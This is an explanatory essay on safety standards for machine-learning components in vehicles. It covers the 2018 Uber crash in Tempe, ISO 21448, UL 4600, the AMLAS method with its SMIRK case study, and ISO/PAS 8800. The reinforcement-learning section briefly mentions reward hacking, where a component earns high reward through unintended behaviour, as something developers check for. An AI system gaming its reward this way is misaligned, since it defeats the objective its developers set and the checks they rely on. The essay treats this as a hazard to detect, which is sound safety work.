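The Volvo's own emergency brake could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British test centre, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

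### The operator and the company

Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down toward where she had put it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

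The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

It also cited research showing that people monitor automation poorly, especially when it rarely fails. The operator had already completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a second person who took notes on the system's behaviour. Uber then gave that job to the driver as well, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The videos they reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking the phone ban. The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety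 division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

### How much was due to machine learning

Machine learning more plausibly explains the unstable labels than any other part of the crash. The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and does not describe how Uber built the classifier. But a trained model could easily make this kind of error with a person walking beside a bicycle at night, because she has features of two classes and few training examples may look like her.

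The NTSB gives two explanations of why the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. In its account of the recorded data, it says this happened because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. In its analysis, it says the system could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to cross there, and it attributes the wrong labels to the difficulty of identifying objects. The second explanation, a perception failure rather than a missing requirement, fits better with the NTSB's description of the software, which could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk if it kept the label "pedestrian" for long enough.

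Most of the other problems came from people's explicit decisions, which Uber had changed by the time it resumed testing in December 2018.

| Source of the problem | At the time of the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, probably trained | Labels kept changing and were never "pedestrian" | Newer software labelled Herzberg correctly in a simulation |
| Requirements | Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Crossing there is a possible goal |
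| Design | A new label erased earlier positions | The system keeps them |
| Design | One second without emergency braking, and no hard braking just to soften an impact | The system brakes at once in both cases |
| Design | Volvo's emergency brake was off | It stays on |
| Organisation | One operator, rarely checked | Two operators, an attention monitor and a safety department |

In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Uber had changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from better perception. But even with the wrong labels, a record of her earlier positions would have shown her moving towards the car's lane, and Volvo's emergency brake did not depend on Uber's classifier.

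The missing requirement is harder to excuse than the wrong labels. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber also used motorised dummies to train its operators for such encounters. So the company had identified the hazard, but it made the operator responsible for controlling it and did not require the software to do so.

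### Why ISO 26262 has little hold on the crash

An engineer who analysed action suppression under ISO 26262 might ask what would happen if a software error made the pause last three seconds instead of one. In Tempe, the pause lasted exactly as long as Uber intended, and the erased positions and disabled Volvo brake were also intended. ISO 26262 does not cover such design choices because, as the introduction to ISO 21448 explains, it "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make the system depart from it.

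The wrong labels are harder to classify. An engineer could call them a systematic fault, meaning an error built into the system rather than a random breakdown, and ISO accepts that such weaknesses can be interpreted this way. But the usual defences against systematic faults rely on checking software against its specification, and a specification for perception is incomplete. ISO therefore placed such weaknesses in a separate standard with its own measures.

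### ISO 21448: known and unknown scenarios

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) as a preliminary specification ten months after the crash. In June 2022 it replaced this with a full standard of the same name, ISO 21448, which covers all levels of driving automation and adds a clause on what happens after release. The standard defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by *functional insufficiencies*.

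Functional insufficiencies come in two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, such as the missing goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A performance insufficiency is a limit on how well the system does its job, such as the unstable labels. Either can be harmless until the car meets a *triggering condition*, a feature of a situation that makes the weakness cause dangerous behaviour. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

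Engineers using the standard sort scenarios into four areas, based on whether they know about the scenario and whether the car behaves dangerously in it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car handles it, and engineers have evidence of this | Engineers have to reduce the risk |
| **Unknown** | Harmless, though nobody has considered it | The car may hurt someone before anybody learns of the weakness |

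The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas. Engineers first specify the function, identify its hazards and set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. They then look for insufficiencies and for conditions that could trigger them. If the risk is too high, they can improve the system, restrict where or how it operates, hand control to a person, or guard against misuse. They test the known scenarios at the level of sensing, planning, actuation (braking and steering) and the complete vehicle. They have to search for the unknown ones, for example with long road trials and simulations, and each scenario they find becomes a known one they can address. After release, they monitor the cars in use for further problems.

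The standard would have treated people crossing away from crosswalks as a known hazardous scenario at Tempe, since Uber was already training operators for it. ISO permits handing control to a person, but it also requires engineers to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while partial automation is on. An emergency plan that depended on an attentive operator would therefore have needed protection against inattention. Engineers may well not have known how changing labels combined with erased positions. To find out, they would have had to test the classifier and the path prediction together, with an object that was hard to classify.

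The standard also covers false alarms, which Uber feared. An annex to ISO's 2021 draft includes a worked example of setting an acceptable rate of false activations for an emergency brake. With such a rate, Uber could have compared the danger of braking unnecessarily with the danger of waiting a second before braking.

ISO 21448 would not have applied to Uber's Tempe car even if it had existed in 2018, because it covers series production vehicles and the car was a development vehicle. It also gives engineers no way to show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain. If a long search finds none, there may be few left, or the engineers may have searched in the wrong places.

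The division into known and unknown is also imprecise. Roadworks are a known hazard, for example, but nobody could list every arrangement of cones, signs and police cars. A team can therefore mark "construction zones" as known without having identified many of the dangerous variants.

### UL 4600: a safety case with prompts

In April 2020 Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards body, published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It developed the standard with Koopman, then chief technology officer of the safety firm Edge Case Research. The 281-page document standardises the argument that the product is safe. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

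UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a safety case built from claims. A developer might claim that the car avoids pedestrians, divide this into smaller claims about detection, prediction and braking, and support each with evidence. The standard also includes long lists of prompts to help the developer find matters the case may have missed. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) sums up these prompts as the question "Have you considered this?"

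The standard prescribes no particular technology and sets no pass mark. A developer can use a neural network, a programmed detector or both, provided the argument holds. This avoids much of the trouble with ISO 26262's tables of methods, where a required technique may not work on a trained model. But a poor set of claims can pass if the assessor is not skilled enough to find the weak ones. The 2023 edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* states that its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and that design teams are expected to add their own prompts.

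After release, the developer uses safety performance indicators to check whether the argument still holds. Edge Case Research (2020) lists three things to check with these indicators: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether data from the road look as expected. Wagner and Carlan, who work for the same firm, distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and near misses, from leading ones, such as the rate of perception failures. Leading indicators can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. When an indicator shows that a claim is false, the developer has to respond, if necessary by taking the whole fleet off the road until it finds the cause.

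Uber already had the data for two leading indicators: the share of time that operators spent looking away from the road, which the cameras had recorded, and how often the system changed an object's label while tracking it. A safety case for the test cars would have had to claim that operators would step in during an emergency, and the first indicator would have cast doubt on that claim before any crash. But an indicator helps only if someone thinks to measure it and sets a sensible limit.

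UL 4600 also only partly covers a crash like the one in Tempe. Underwriters Laboratories excludes road testing from the standard's scope, and The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* notes that the standard gives no guidance on human supervision. The NTSB pointed out the road-testing exclusion in 2019, while the standard was still awaiting approval, and recommended that regulators require and review safety plans for test cars.

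### Comparing the imagined system with the real one

A safety case completed before release describes the system as its developers imagine it, but the real cars, roads and people may differ. In their 2019 framework, McDermid and colleagues proposed comparing the imagined system with the running one and updating the safety case as the system's behaviour changes. Machine learning would help extract evidence for the safety case from operating data.

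Uber's written procedures described an operator whose hands hovered over the wheel, whose foot hovered over the brake and whose eyes were on the road, but videos showed operators using phones. Uber also assumed that pedestrians would cross at crosswalks, though they often did not. The company already had the information needed to correct both assumptions, but nobody had the job of checking the assumptions against it.

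The framework adds a duty that continues after release, which the five York principles lack. But if a trained model extracts the evidence, engineers need grounds for trusting that model too, since it could miss the same rare events as the one in the car. A comparison can also only reveal differences in what the cars record. If a detector misses a pedestrian completely and no collision follows, the log may contain no sign that the pedestrian was there.

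Wagner and Carlan later described a similar arrangement as a "live" safety case. Its claims are linked to current test results and fleet data, so software can flag which parts of the argument a change affects. This is practical for claims with a measurable limit, such as a rate of perception failures, but a claim that the company has a good safety culture still needs human judgement.

### How much unknown risk is acceptable

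Critics can fairly object that neither standard specifies when to stop looking for unknown hazards. ISO 21448 requires the absence of "unreasonable" risk but lets the developer choose the acceptance criterion. The 2021 draft's example is one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, but it gives no value for X. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that what counts as unreasonable depends on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. UL 4600 does not set acceptable levels of risk either. A company as careless as Uber was in 2018 could therefore choose a lenient limit and meet it.

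One reply is to require a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated cars must cause less harm than the human driving they replace. ISO 34502, a related standard on test scenarios (ISO, 2022), has one annex on this approach and another on using constrained random tests to find unknown critical scenarios. This criterion is easy to understand, but a developer would need an enormous number of test miles to show before release that its cars meet it. Like an average miss rate, it can also hide the fact that some group, such as people pushing bicycles, is worse off.

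Koopman and Wagner proposed a "positive trust balance" in 2020 to deal with the lack of early data. The developer argues that the risk will probably be low, based on careful engineering, testing, feedback after release and a sound safety culture, and then checks this prediction on the road. Wagner and Carlan add that developers must not set low standards at first on the grounds that later updates will fix the problems. They want the acceptance criteria to follow regulation, good industry practice and society's expectations.

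This is a reasonable way to decide about a first release, but it doesn't supply the missing numerical limit on risk. It makes the decision depend on whether the organisation deserves trust rather than on how much risk remains, and the evidence for trust is partly a matter of opinion. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) argues that the complexity of automated driving creates uncertainty in the assurance process itself, particularly for the risks that ISO 21448 covers. If this is right, a precise limit would give false comfort, because developers could not measure the unknown part of the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. The better defence of the two standards is that the acceptable level of risk is a public decision for regulators, although nobody had made that decision in Arizona in 2018.

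## AMLAS: a safety case for one machine-learning component

UL 4600 requires a safety case but leaves developers to work out how to argue that a machine-learning component is safe. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) set out a method for that component alone in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Two of them had helped to propose the five principles of software safety. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of the method in a journal paper, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

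AMLAS has six stages that run alongside development, and each adds a part to the safety case. Each stage comes with a pattern, which is a diagram of claims with blanks for the project's details. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release and then stay fixed. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs.

### Scoping and safety requirements

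In the scoping stage, the developer claims that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. The evidence consists of those requirements and descriptions of the component, the system around it and the operating conditions. The requirements do not mention machine learning yet. The stop-sign detector has three:

- It detects a sign in the right place in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
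- It reports a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It locates signs to within 1.2 metres.

Paterson and colleagues say such figures should follow from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, but they don't show the calculation.

This stage assumes that the wider safety process has allocated the right requirements. If Uber had given its software a requirement that covered only pedestrians at crosswalks, it could have completed all six stages without noticing the omission. The allocation also depends on what people are expected to do. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, when they rely on human oversight.

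The second stage turns these requirements into ones that developers can test on a model. Developers argue that the new requirements keep the meaning of the old ones, using expert review or simulation as evidence. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses, false detections and how well the predicted box fits the object. The model has to score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

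The argument can fail here in the same way as the Airbus logic at Warsaw, which used thresholds of 12 tonnes and 72 knots to decide whether the aircraft was "on the ground". Because the score combines several kinds of error, a detector might reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs. Paterson and colleagues therefore want developers to show that the score guarantees all three original requirements. They list the choice of precise metrics among the method's open questions.

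### The four data properties

In the third stage, the developer claims that the data are good enough to train and check the model. The training data partly replace a specification, so under AMLAS the developer must write requirements for them, organised around four properties. The examples below come from *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), which presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, a simulated emergency-braking system.

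| Property | Meaning | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the conditions and sensors of the system in use | Images show a road as the car's own camera would see it |
| Completeness | The data cover the full range of those conditions | Pedestrians appear at distances from 10 to 100 metres, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h |
| Balance | The data contain enough examples of each class that matters | The numbers of men, women and children are fair |
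| Accuracy | Labels and measurements are correct | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger than it needs to be |

The evidence is a record of how the developers produced the data, a justification of the data requirements and a check of each property. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not have. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain because they find too few in the data.

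The amount of data needed for completeness grows quickly with the number of features. The stop-sign example lists six features with three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations, although some of them cannot occur. The list includes rain and fog but not snow, so a data set could be complete by this standard without including any snowy roads.

### Training, verification and deployment

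In the training stage, the developer claims that the development process was sound and that the chosen model meets its requirements on the internal test data, which the developer keeps out of training. The test results and a log of design decisions support these claims. Paterson and colleagues describe training many models, discarding those that fail, and choosing the one with the best compromise between misses and false alarms. But with enough candidates, one may pass by luck on those particular test images.

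Verification guards against this by testing the model on data that the developers have never used, to support the claim that it still meets its requirements. These data need not be balanced or complete, but they should include realistic cases that the model is likely to get wrong, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The evidence can also include a mathematical proof, for example that fog up to a certain density cannot change the model's answer for any of the tested images. Such proofs do not yet work for many of the large networks that industry uses. Even independent test images may lack the same kinds of cases as the training images, especially if both come from the same simulator.

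The last claim is that the component still meets its safety requirements inside the finished system. The developer supports it with a log of assumptions about deployment, a check of the real hardware and software, integration tests and a plan for monitoring. For example, if the computer in a car needs a lighter version of the model with rounded parameters, the developer has to repeat the verification tests on that version. The 2025 revision made recording the assumptions and checking the hardware separate activities.

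Monitoring can miss a hazard that nobody thought to record. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer, now in clinical use, where new hazards emerged during deployment. In one, the system classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue. The discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

### SMIRK's requirements and data

SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on country roads in a driving simulator. A group of Swedish research institutes and companies built it and released the code, the data and the safety case. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its inventors.

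A radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. When it finds one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects the object if it looks too different from the images that network was trained on. SMIRK brakes at full power only if the object passes both checks and satisfies a few common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground.

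Borg and colleagues call the anomaly detector and the rules a "safety cage". It is a runtime monitor that, when triggered, stops the car from braking. They wanted it because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but can do nothing about sudden braking for no reason.

Borg and colleagues kept the operating conditions very simple: clear daylight, a single-lane road, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The main requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Lower-level requirements set numerical limits on the pedestrian detector. They took one of these limits, a detection rate of 93% within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could reach it. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

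Each of the simulator's eight human figures went through 616 scripted scenarios, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cones and other shapes that SMIRK should ignore. The training data contained three of the figures: a casually dressed man, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual clothes. The verification data had 208,884 images and contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, as well as cubes and pyramids. Engineers who had not developed the model led the verification.

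### What the tests found

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

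The detector alone produced too many false detections. The safety cage corrected this by rejecting every cube and pyramid, but it also rejected real people. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the last row of the table casts doubt on this. The written requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while the test report uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK's result was 2.3%, which is within the test report's limit but does not meet the written requirement.

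Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, selected from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h), which hit them at almost full speed. This still counted as a pass because the requirement was to begin braking. Better detection could hardly have helped at that distance, but the result shows that the system can meet its braking requirement and still not prevent harm.

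Borg and colleagues acknowledge substantial limits. They warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not worked out how the safety case would carry over to one. The simulated scenery barely varies apart from moving clouds, so the detector met very few things it might mistake for a person. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

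### The construction worker

The published counts also show a problem that Borg and colleagues do not discuss. The safety cage added 2,762 misses on the verification data, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them (92%) were in images of men. The only man in the verification data was the construction worker. This is probably because the anomaly detector was trained only on people in ordinary clothes, so it classified images of the worker as anomalous.

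All the figures went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the close-range images should show the worker. If so, SMIRK missed him in more than 8% of those images, above the 7% limit. The overall miss rate of 3.2% hides this because SMIRK rarely missed the other two figures at that distance. The only group Borg and colleagues examined separately was children, whom the detector often missed at long range. The four system tests with the construction worker did not reveal the problem either, because SMIRK braked at once in all of them.

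### From missed images to missed people

An average miss rate also doesn't show how misses are distributed over time. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, the most SMIRK's requirement allows at close range, and the misses are independent. The probability of ten misses in a row is then 0.07¹⁰, or about 3 in a trillion. SMIRK's camera takes ten images a second, so a full second without a detection would practically never happen.

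If the detector never recognises 1% of pedestrians because of their clothing, and misses everyone else in about 6% of images, the average miss rate is still 7%. But the probability that a pedestrian goes undetected for ten images is about 1%, more than three billion times higher than if misses were independent. Poor light could have the same effect, because it lasts from one image to the next.

SMIRK's results show this clustering. With the safety cage on, SMIRK missed pedestrians within 80 metres in about 2% of images. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of the five-image sequences would have contained two or more, but the measured share was about six times as high. SMIRK's design can also prolong a mistake, because once the anomaly detector rejects an object, the system keeps ignoring it.

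The safety of the system therefore depends on the detector's accuracy on single images and also on how many images the system needs before it acts, how far away the person is and how quickly the car can stop.

### Deriving a limit from a safety target

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) includes the kind of calculation missing from the stop-sign and SMIRK examples. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, considers a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows its detector to fail in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the detector reports one in at least 6 of them.

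The system therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more images. If each miss is independent and has probability *p*, the probability of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result stays within the target if *p* is no higher than about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which lowers the probability of failure to about 5 in 100,000. A detector that misses one image in ten could therefore be good enough for this system, provided the misses are independent.

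Misses in successive images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges, because the images show nearly the same scene. Pai therefore uses the formula to set the requirements but not to verify them. To verify them, testers have to use real image sequences and check how often the system misses the same sign in every image. This check is essential because if the detector missed some signs in all 12 images and never missed the others, a 10% miss rate per image would mean missing one sign in ten, 500 times the target.

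Dependence also affects how much test data a developer needs. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images would keep the measured miss rate within 0.012 of the true one, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Twelve images of the same approach do not count as 12 independent images, so a developer would need far more than 26,400 frames of video. Pai has not yet included false alarms and accepts that this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

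### Reinforcement learning

A component trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data as it learns, so the third stage of AMLAS has no fixed set of labelled examples to examine. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The four data properties still apply. For example, a simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy) and cover the operating environment (completeness). Developers also record the reward function in their log and look for reward hacking, where the component earns a high reward through unintended behaviour.

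The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements. It must have at least a 60% probability of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The verification team ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle.

| | Internal test | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
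|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Trials that started near the obstacle exposed two failures that the random trials had not, and Imrie and colleagues advise the developers to go back to the data stage. Verification worked as intended here, but the evidence for the earlier passes was weak. With 1,000 internal trials, the margin of error on 60.2% is about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The second requirement limits time in unsafe zones, but the test compares that limit with an average. An average of 15.9 steps is compatible with many missions that spend more than 20 steps in those zones.

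### SACE and the system around the component

AMLAS assumes that someone has already found the right requirements, so another method has to supply them. For autonomous systems, York's method is SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues. Its eight stages run from defining the operating context and the hazardous scenarios to verifying the complete system. SACE relies on AMLAS for components that use machine learning. The latest version of SACE mainly revises the verification stage.

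SACE divides the top-level claim in two. The developer has to argue that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside that context. The second part covers cases such as a car that drives into heavy snow it was not designed for. The car has to detect that it is leaving its operating context and needs a strategy for keeping the risk low until a person takes over or it stops.

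Like UL 4600, SACE does not specify how safe is safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues assume that developers already have an acceptable definition. SACE also covers only the work before release, so managing safety in operation needs separate guidance.

### How a tidy argument can hide weak evidence

The main criticism of such safety cases is that a complete diagram looks equally convincing whether the evidence under it is strong or weak. SMIRK's safety case contains all 34 of the documents and data sets that AMLAS prescribed in 2021. Yet it records a requirement as met when the result breaches the written limit, and it does not report that the detector probably missed one of the three test figures too often. These problems remained even though its writers formally inspected the requirements and the data specification and used a separate team for verification. AMLAS required them to document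 each step, but this did not ensure that anyone would notice that 1% had become 3%.

One response is to add confidence arguments, which explain why a claim or piece of evidence should be believed. SACE's diagrams mark where developers must provide one, for example to show that the list of hazardous scenarios is sufficient. Paterson and colleagues say that confidence arguments may be appropriate for the descriptions used in scoping, but leave them out of the AMLAS diagrams for clarity. For SMIRK, such an argument would have had to explain why three figures in ordinary clothes were enough to train an anomaly detector, which is hard to do well. Pai also describes work by Burton and colleagues that uses subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain opinions, to express how much doubt remains about a performance requirement.

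Confidence arguments help only if their writers are willing to find their own evidence inadequate. The same team usually writes both the safety argument and the confidence argument, and it can make both look tidy even if the evidence is inadequate.

Trying to refute a claim tests it more directly than collecting support for it. Given the claim "the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians", a reviewer looks for any group of people for whom it is false. AMLAS encourages this in its verification stage, and Assurance 2.0, a newer approach to safety cases, requires developers to record and answer doubts about their claims. Trying to refute claims was more productive in the two published examples. The 250 trials near the obstacle revealed more than 1,500 random trials did, and counting results separately for each figure revealed the problem with the construction worker.

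A search for counterexamples can still miss those that the searchers don't think of, so it works best when outsiders can join in. SMIRK is unusually open, which makes this possible. Even so, Borg and colleagues report that the companies were so worried about liability that the project removed most of the record of what each partner had contributed.

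## ISO/PAS 8800 applied to a battery estimator and a language model

AMLAS is guidance from a university. The car industry's equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full international standard and with less agreement among its members. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. Most of it concerns machine learning, although ISO chose not to go into detail about particular methods such as deep neural networks.

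ISO/PAS 8800 extends two existing standards. Developers follow an adapted ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and an extended ISO 21448 for harm caused by functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, which applies to functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

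*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 within one vehicle function. It puts the trained model and the AI system that contains it under ISO/PAS 8800. It keeps ordinary code that prepares the model's input under ISO 26262, even if that code is part of the same AI system.

Two annexes of ISO/PAS 8800 cover questions that the Waterloo group raised in 2017. One analyses where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning, and the other discusses how to identify software units inside a neural network. Both are informative, so developers don't have to follow them.

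ISO/PAS 8800 excludes hazard analysis, which engineers do for the whole vehicle under the older standards. It also sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because, according to its introduction, the uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast. It concentrates instead on "principles" for building a safety case for each project. By 2024, then, the industry had an official document on machine learning in cars, but it offered mainly principles.

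### From a vehicle hazard to a requirement on the model

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 as an iterative process based on the V model. Developers start the safety argument and define the AI safety requirements, then prepare the data and build the model. They verify the AI system, validate it inside the larger system and monitor it after release. They must reapprove any modified version before it goes back into use.

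Work on the model can also lead to changes in requirements higher up the V. If developers find that suitable data are hard to obtain, that the model generalises poorly to new conditions, or that they cannot produce enough evidence, Skoglund and colleagues explain that the engineers of the surrounding system adjust its design or its requirements. They might restrict the operating conditions or add a different kind of sensor. This is a realistic way to develop a trained component, but it also lets a team relax a requirement that its model has just failed. The safety case would then have to show which other part of the car controls the risk.

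Developers derive the AI safety requirements from six sources:

- what the function is supposed to do
- the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers have allocated to the AI system
- a definition of the inputs it can receive
- general safety properties of AI, such as robustness
- safety analyses of the AI system
- insufficiencies that people discover during operation

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm illustrate this with a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their scenario, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the perception software wrongly locates it on the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

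Abbaspour and colleagues rate this hazard QM (no special safety work) under ISO 26262, because the driver remains responsible for the car. If they had judged the situation one step harder to control, the standard's table would have given ASIL A. ISO 21448 calls for a further assessment of the remaining risk whatever the ASIL, since the event could injure someone and the driver might not be able to prevent it. They therefore warn developers against exempting a trained component from safety analysis because of a QM rating.

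They refine one requirement, that the car confirm its location with diverse sensors, into nine detailed ones. For robustness, the detector's accuracy must fall by less than 1% when GPS is wrong by five metres. They also analyse what happens if the car leaves the permitted area unnoticed, and from this they derive a requirement that the software compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

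The numbers are illustrative, and two of them are hard to reconcile. The detector has to classify the car's location correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it classifies five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, of which the first limit allows 1,800 to be wrong and the second allows one. The limits agree only if a run of consecutive errors counts as one false classification, but then the car could treat an ordinary road as a motorway for six minutes and still meet both.

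Abbaspour and colleagues propose comparing the measured risk with a target for the whole vehicle, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightening the requirements if the car misses it. They do not calculate how 99% or 0.80 relates to that target. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats this gap as a general weakness of the specification. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates that developers can test on the AI component. According to the framework, nobody can take that division for granted in cars that drive themselves but need a person to take over on request.

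### Data and the safety argument

The specification defines a separate lifecycle for data sets. Developers write requirements for the data set, design and assemble it, verify and validate it, and maintain it afterwards. They also carry out a safety analysis to find gaps in it. Each AI safety requirement needs a link to the data requirements that support it, and each data requirement needs a link back. For the hands-off feature, a requirement to recognise roads that run beside motorways would lead to a requirement for recordings from such roads.

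Much of this resembles the data stage of AMLAS. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) discusses properties that developers have to consider, including completeness, which AMLAS also uses, and independence, which matters most between training and test data. According to the paper, a main difficulty is that developers change their data sets quickly and the safety analysis has to keep up. A team that adds recordings every week could otherwise be relying on an analysis of an outdated data set.

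The safety argument spans the lifecycle, as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) also notes. ISO provides an example of its structure, categories of evidence, and a discussion of how numerical targets and qualitative arguments work together. The developer must still take the hazards and acceptable risk from the vehicle-level analysis, choose the metrics and their limits, and judge whether the evidence is enough. Two developers could therefore follow the same clauses and accept very different error rates.

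### A neural network that estimates battery charge

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, applied the specification to an estimator of a battery's state of charge, the share of its capacity that remains. No sensor measures this directly, so conventional estimators add up the current that flows in and out, read the battery's voltage at rest, or use a physical model of its chemistry. A neural network can estimate the charge from voltage, current and temperature, and may handle the battery's complicated behaviour better.

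The battery's control system uses the estimate to prevent overcharging. If the battery is 95% full and the estimate is 70%, the system may overcharge it. The battery can then overheat, its electrolyte can decompose, and in extreme cases it can enter thermal runaway, in which the heat drives reactions that produce more heat. Skoglund and colleagues therefore paid particular attention to underestimates. They regard gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment as the most severe hazard.

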